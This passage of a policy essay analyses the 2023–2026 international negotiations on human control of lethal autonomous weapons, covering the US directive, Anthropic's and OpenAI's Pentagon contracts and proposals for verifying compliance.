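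The group made more progress on practical limits. Its 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), listed limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration and geographical scope, along with training for operators. Later that year, states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about binding rules could work on the same text.

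The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted that text and revised it repeatedly. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version would have banned weapons that lacked "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. This was close to what campaigners wanted, because the lack of control would by itself have made a weapon unlawful. But the meaning of "context-appropriate" was open to argument. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether it meant people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected a target. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

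The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gave control a different role, as a means of obeying the law: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure the use and effects" of the weapons comply with international law. A separate rule prohibited using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair had moved the sentence on control from the general principles to the prohibitions and restrictions.

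The December draft also listed what states "should" do to secure control:

- put the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal duties;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning in the field;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
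- keep it inside a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

These are largely the limits that Article 36 and others had proposed. The fourth limit is weaker than it looks, because its "and/or" wording lets an army choose a self-destruct timer instead of an off switch.

### Moving the word "human"

The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". In the old phrase, "human" describes both nouns, but in the new one it describes only "judgment".

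According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Israel's delegate welcomed the change, saying the old phrase was easy to read as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army uses. Greece and Canada preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one. Greece's reason was that the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

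Singapore objected to a proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the system. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. This is a good objection to applying the phrase to every weapon, but it gives little reason to drop it for a munition that searches for six hours, since a person would have time to intervene if the army gave them a communications link to it.

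The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but insisted that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack. On that view, a boundary programmed into a munition counts as control if someone has judged that it will keep the particular attack lawful. The new word order makes it easier for an army to rely on a standard boundary that nobody has reconsidered for the town being attacked. But the text still requires human judgement, so an army that did this would have a weak case that it had complied.

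States disputed the verbs as much as the nouns. Bangladesh complained that "can limit" and "include" would make the safeguards optional, while Canada argued that the measures should depend on the context and need not all apply at once. The ICRC replied to such arguments that every measure was necessary, and that armies already had a lot of freedom in applying the list because it set no maximum area or duration.

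On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing. In the December draft, it had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the chair explained that some delegations considered "shall" to be treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, but both accepted the new draft as a basis for further work.

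The group adopted its report late on the night of 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair described the central element as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict" (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. It also describes the remaining legal standard as IHL alone, which is slightly narrower than the chair's phrase. Human rights law can also apply during a war, for instance when soldiers police an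 occupied town.

The loss of the explicit reference to predictability matters most for human control. A crew can't anticipate a weapon's effects unless the weapon behaves predictably, so the duty to control effects may still imply that it must. But a lawyer reviewing the weapon now has to argue for this requirement instead of citing it.

The chair also recorded an understanding about which weapons the text covers. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation, the formation counts as a "specific group of targets", and a weapon sent against it apparently falls outside the characterisation, while a weapon that searches for any member of a class is covered. The American directive draws a similar line. The chair's understanding would exempt the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile in some of its uses.

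Türkiye joined the consensus but interpreted the text so narrowly that it would change nothing. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. She added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. UNODA's page for the meeting (2026) lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

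### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC was willing to start negotiations from the group's draft but wanted two further rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for both.

The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. A munition that recognises tanks would remain lawful even though it kills the crew, because the tank triggers it.

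The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire or misuse them. A ban would protect the man with the rifle at the checkpoint whoever he was, without anyone having to prove that software can't judge his status.

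The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't become a civilian vehicle in this way. Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, but the December version referred only to "military objects", which could include the bus while it carried soldiers.

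The restriction has a real military disadvantage. In many wars fighters travel in ordinary pick-up trucks, and an army couldn't send an autonomous weapon to search for those. It could still use a weapon directed by a person to attack a truck that a person had identified. The ban on targeting people would also require several governments to accept something they have already refused. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the 1997 mine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries bordering Russia or Belarus decided to leave it. ThePrint counts recent European withdrawals among the tensions surrounding the Geneva talks.

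### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report, gives the result as 163 in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. The United States had voted in favour of a milder resolution on these weapons in 2024, which the General Assembly passed by 166 votes to 3.

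Such General Assembly resolutions don't bind the CCW's members, and voting for one commits a government to less than supporting a negotiating mandate in Geneva does. By September only 76 states had expressed support for moving to negotiations there, 70 of them CCW members, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 were still a majority of the treaty's 128 members.

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

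On the first morning Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda and stopped formal proceedings before noon. The dispute about who could attend continued all week. On the last day a delegation from Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the convention, shouted at the conference's president over the exclusion of non-members.

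Early on 21 November the conference agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts may recommend the instrument's legal form, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is possible. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of the year.

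States can write a complete treaty under a mandate to "elaborate" or to "negotiate" if they all want one, so the difference between the two words has limited importance. The new mandate is more specific than the 2021 mandate, which referred only to possible measures. But it doesn't commit states to a binding result, so a government that opposes one can take part for two years without having to change its position.

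### Who stood in the way

Press accounts differ on which countries opposed restrictions. UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”* (2026), relaying Euronews, names all three. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* reports that these three and several others considered the demands premature and excessive. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, quoted by Yeni Şafak, mentions only the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding measure.

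Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that diplomats told the newspaper Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith. The American delegates, by contrast, had looked for a text everyone could accept, though they too resisted a binding treaty.

This account seems the most reliable because AFP independently described Russia's procedural blockade and the American counterproposal. There is less evidence about Israel's role. Israel argued for the weaker phrase in September and voted against the October resolution, but none of these reports describes any specific action by Israel that stopped a stronger mandate in November.

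Other governments may have benefited from Russia's obstruction. The same Guardian coverage reports that South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, but also that European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless some of the governments are open to a protocol but don't want one yet.

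Under the consensus rule, either Russia's or the United States' objection was enough to stop a binding mandate. If Russia had cooperated, the conference would probably have finished earlier with a similar text. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could adopt strong rules there by a vote, but the countries that build most autonomous weapons would probably not join. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

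### The American standard

Since 2012, the United States has had its own wording in Directive 3000.09, which requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive sets no fixed level. American officials have told other governments that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

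The standard doesn't require a person in the loop. A commander who studies the situation carefully and then launches a munition that nobody can call back may have exercised appropriate judgment. This is why American diplomats have long preferred "judgment" to "control".

Other parts of the directive are more demanding. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions from an operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, with clear procedures for switching it on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it may not select new targets by itself.

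Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the armed forces receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these approvals when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

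Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles;
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles in a similar way;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

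The directive exempts the uses that worry people least. It neither exempts nor forbids a munition that searches for people. Three officials could approve one if they were satisfied with the tests, the safeguards and the legal advice.

The directive is also only a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update. But Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and to report each year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

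Austria wants rules that no government can change by itself. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Austria wants to finish a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and argued that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes.

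Russia's delegate also called human control important for complying with IHL, but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States also makes this decision for itself. However, it publishes its procedure, so members of Congress and journalists can ask whether the Pentagon followed it, whereas Russia's formula gives outsiders no comparable standard.

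China's position is less clear. It supports developing rules within the CCW but abstained in October. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described its stance to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to impose a limit that the directive doesn't contain. The terms of its contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use". He then gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

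Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he objected that current AI models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without people. He said that he had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. But they would not let a company decide which lawful operations its product could support. In their view the law and the department's own policies already set the limits, and a commander shouldn't have to worry during a crisis that a supplier might object.

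On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Claude was still in use when the war on Iran began the next day.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

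OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. According to the terms it published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI added that the contract fixed those standards as they stood at the time, so later policy changes would not loosen them. But the department's 2023 directive requires appropriate human judgement, and it lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without further human input. A restriction tied to that policy may therefore rule out very little.

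OpenAI's decision to supply its models only through the cloud could be a more effective limit, because a small drone that has lost its link can't use a model running in a data centre. But the decision restricts only OpenAI's models, and the army can put other software on the drone. Much of the software that recognises vehicles or steers munitions isn't a large language model.

A supplier also has trouble checking whether its customer follows the contract, because the operations are secret and the model may be one component in another company's system. Even a contract that the army followed perfectly wouldn't have prevented the reported use of Claude in Iran, where people approved targets that software had proposed.

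Anthropic's refusal made the government defend its position in public and meant the Pentagon would have to replace a model its staff already relied on. But a company can change its terms when it changes owners or needs money, and voters can't remove its managers. Even a contract that keeps one product out of a weapon can't give an operator time, information or the authority to refuse an attack.

### What an army would have to change

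The munition described earlier searches 100 square kilometres around a town for 6 hours, with no data link, looking for a type of lorry that carries missile launchers. The wordings would require different changes before a launch.

| Wording | What the army would have to do |
|---|---|
| Guiding principles (2019) | Perhaps nothing new, if it can point to a human role in design or launch |
| US directive | Obtain senior approval, test the munition realistically, train the crew, and have a commander judge its use |
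| GGE draft (December 2025) | Set limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes, fit a timer or an off switch, and be able to anticipate the effects |
| GGE elements (September 2026) | Show that control and human judgement make the attack lawful, without an express requirement of predictability |
| ICRC's additions | Restrict the profile to purpose-built military vehicles and exclude anything that represents people |

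None of the texts sets a numerical limit that would rule the munition out. Six hours and 100 square kilometres are limits, so the army could claim that it had followed the December list. It would have more difficulty with the requirement to anticipate and limit the effects, because it couldn't know which vehicles would enter the town in the fifth hour. The ICRC's additions would prohibit targeting converted civilian lorries, but they wouldn't prevent the software from misidentifying a bus as a launcher.

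States could add numerical limits to a treaty, such as a maximum search time over land. This would give armies a clear rule, but a single limit would not suit either deserts or cities well. Negotiators could instead require each army to set its own limits for each type of terrain, write them down before an operation, and explain any exception. Armies could still choose loose limits, but they would have to defend them afterwards.

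### Checking compliance

The December draft provides for little outside checking. It encourages states to exchange information about legal reviews and requires them to investigate incidents themselves, so an army that wants to hide a failure of control would be examining its own conduct.

Inspectors could check some things on the weapon itself, such as whether it has a radio receiver, how much fuel it carries, and whether its self-destruct timer works. The software is harder to check, because two drones with identical hardware can have different target profiles, and a technician can replace a profile in minutes. A government will also hesitate to show its code to foreigners, because an enemy who knows a weapon's target profile can disguise its own vehicles.

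In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in which the army keeps a sealed record of each attack, including the sensor data, the operator's decision and the time. A computer calculates a hash from the record, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. The army gives only the hash to an international body. If somebody later disputes the attack, inspectors can ask for the record, recalculate the hash, and see whether it matches.

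The hash keeps the record secret until inspectors need it and reveals any later tampering. It can't show that the record was true when the army made it, or that the army recorded every attack. Inspectors could compare the number of records with the number of munitions used, and with craters, wreckage and witnesses' accounts.

They wouldn't need to read every record, because a random sample would probably reveal frequent violations, though it might miss rare ones. If an army promised its operators at least ten minutes to examine each target but broke that promise in 5% of attacks, a random sample of 60 records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If the army broke the promise in only 1% of attacks, the chance would be about 45%.

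Time on a screen is also easier to record than judgement. An operator may spend the ten minutes thinking about the target, or decide in the first five seconds and wait. The planted errors that armies can use in exercises would help inspectors assess judgement if they could choose some of the errors and see how many the operators caught.

A ban on targeting people would be simpler to verify in some respects, because a target profile of a human body would be unlawful wherever the army used it. Investigators who recovered a drone with its memory intact might be able to prove a violation without reconstructing what its crew knew. But explosions destroy memory, and an army could add the forbidden profile on the day of an attack. The CCW has no inspectors, and every method of verification depends on a government letting inspectors in or an opponent recovering the wreckage.
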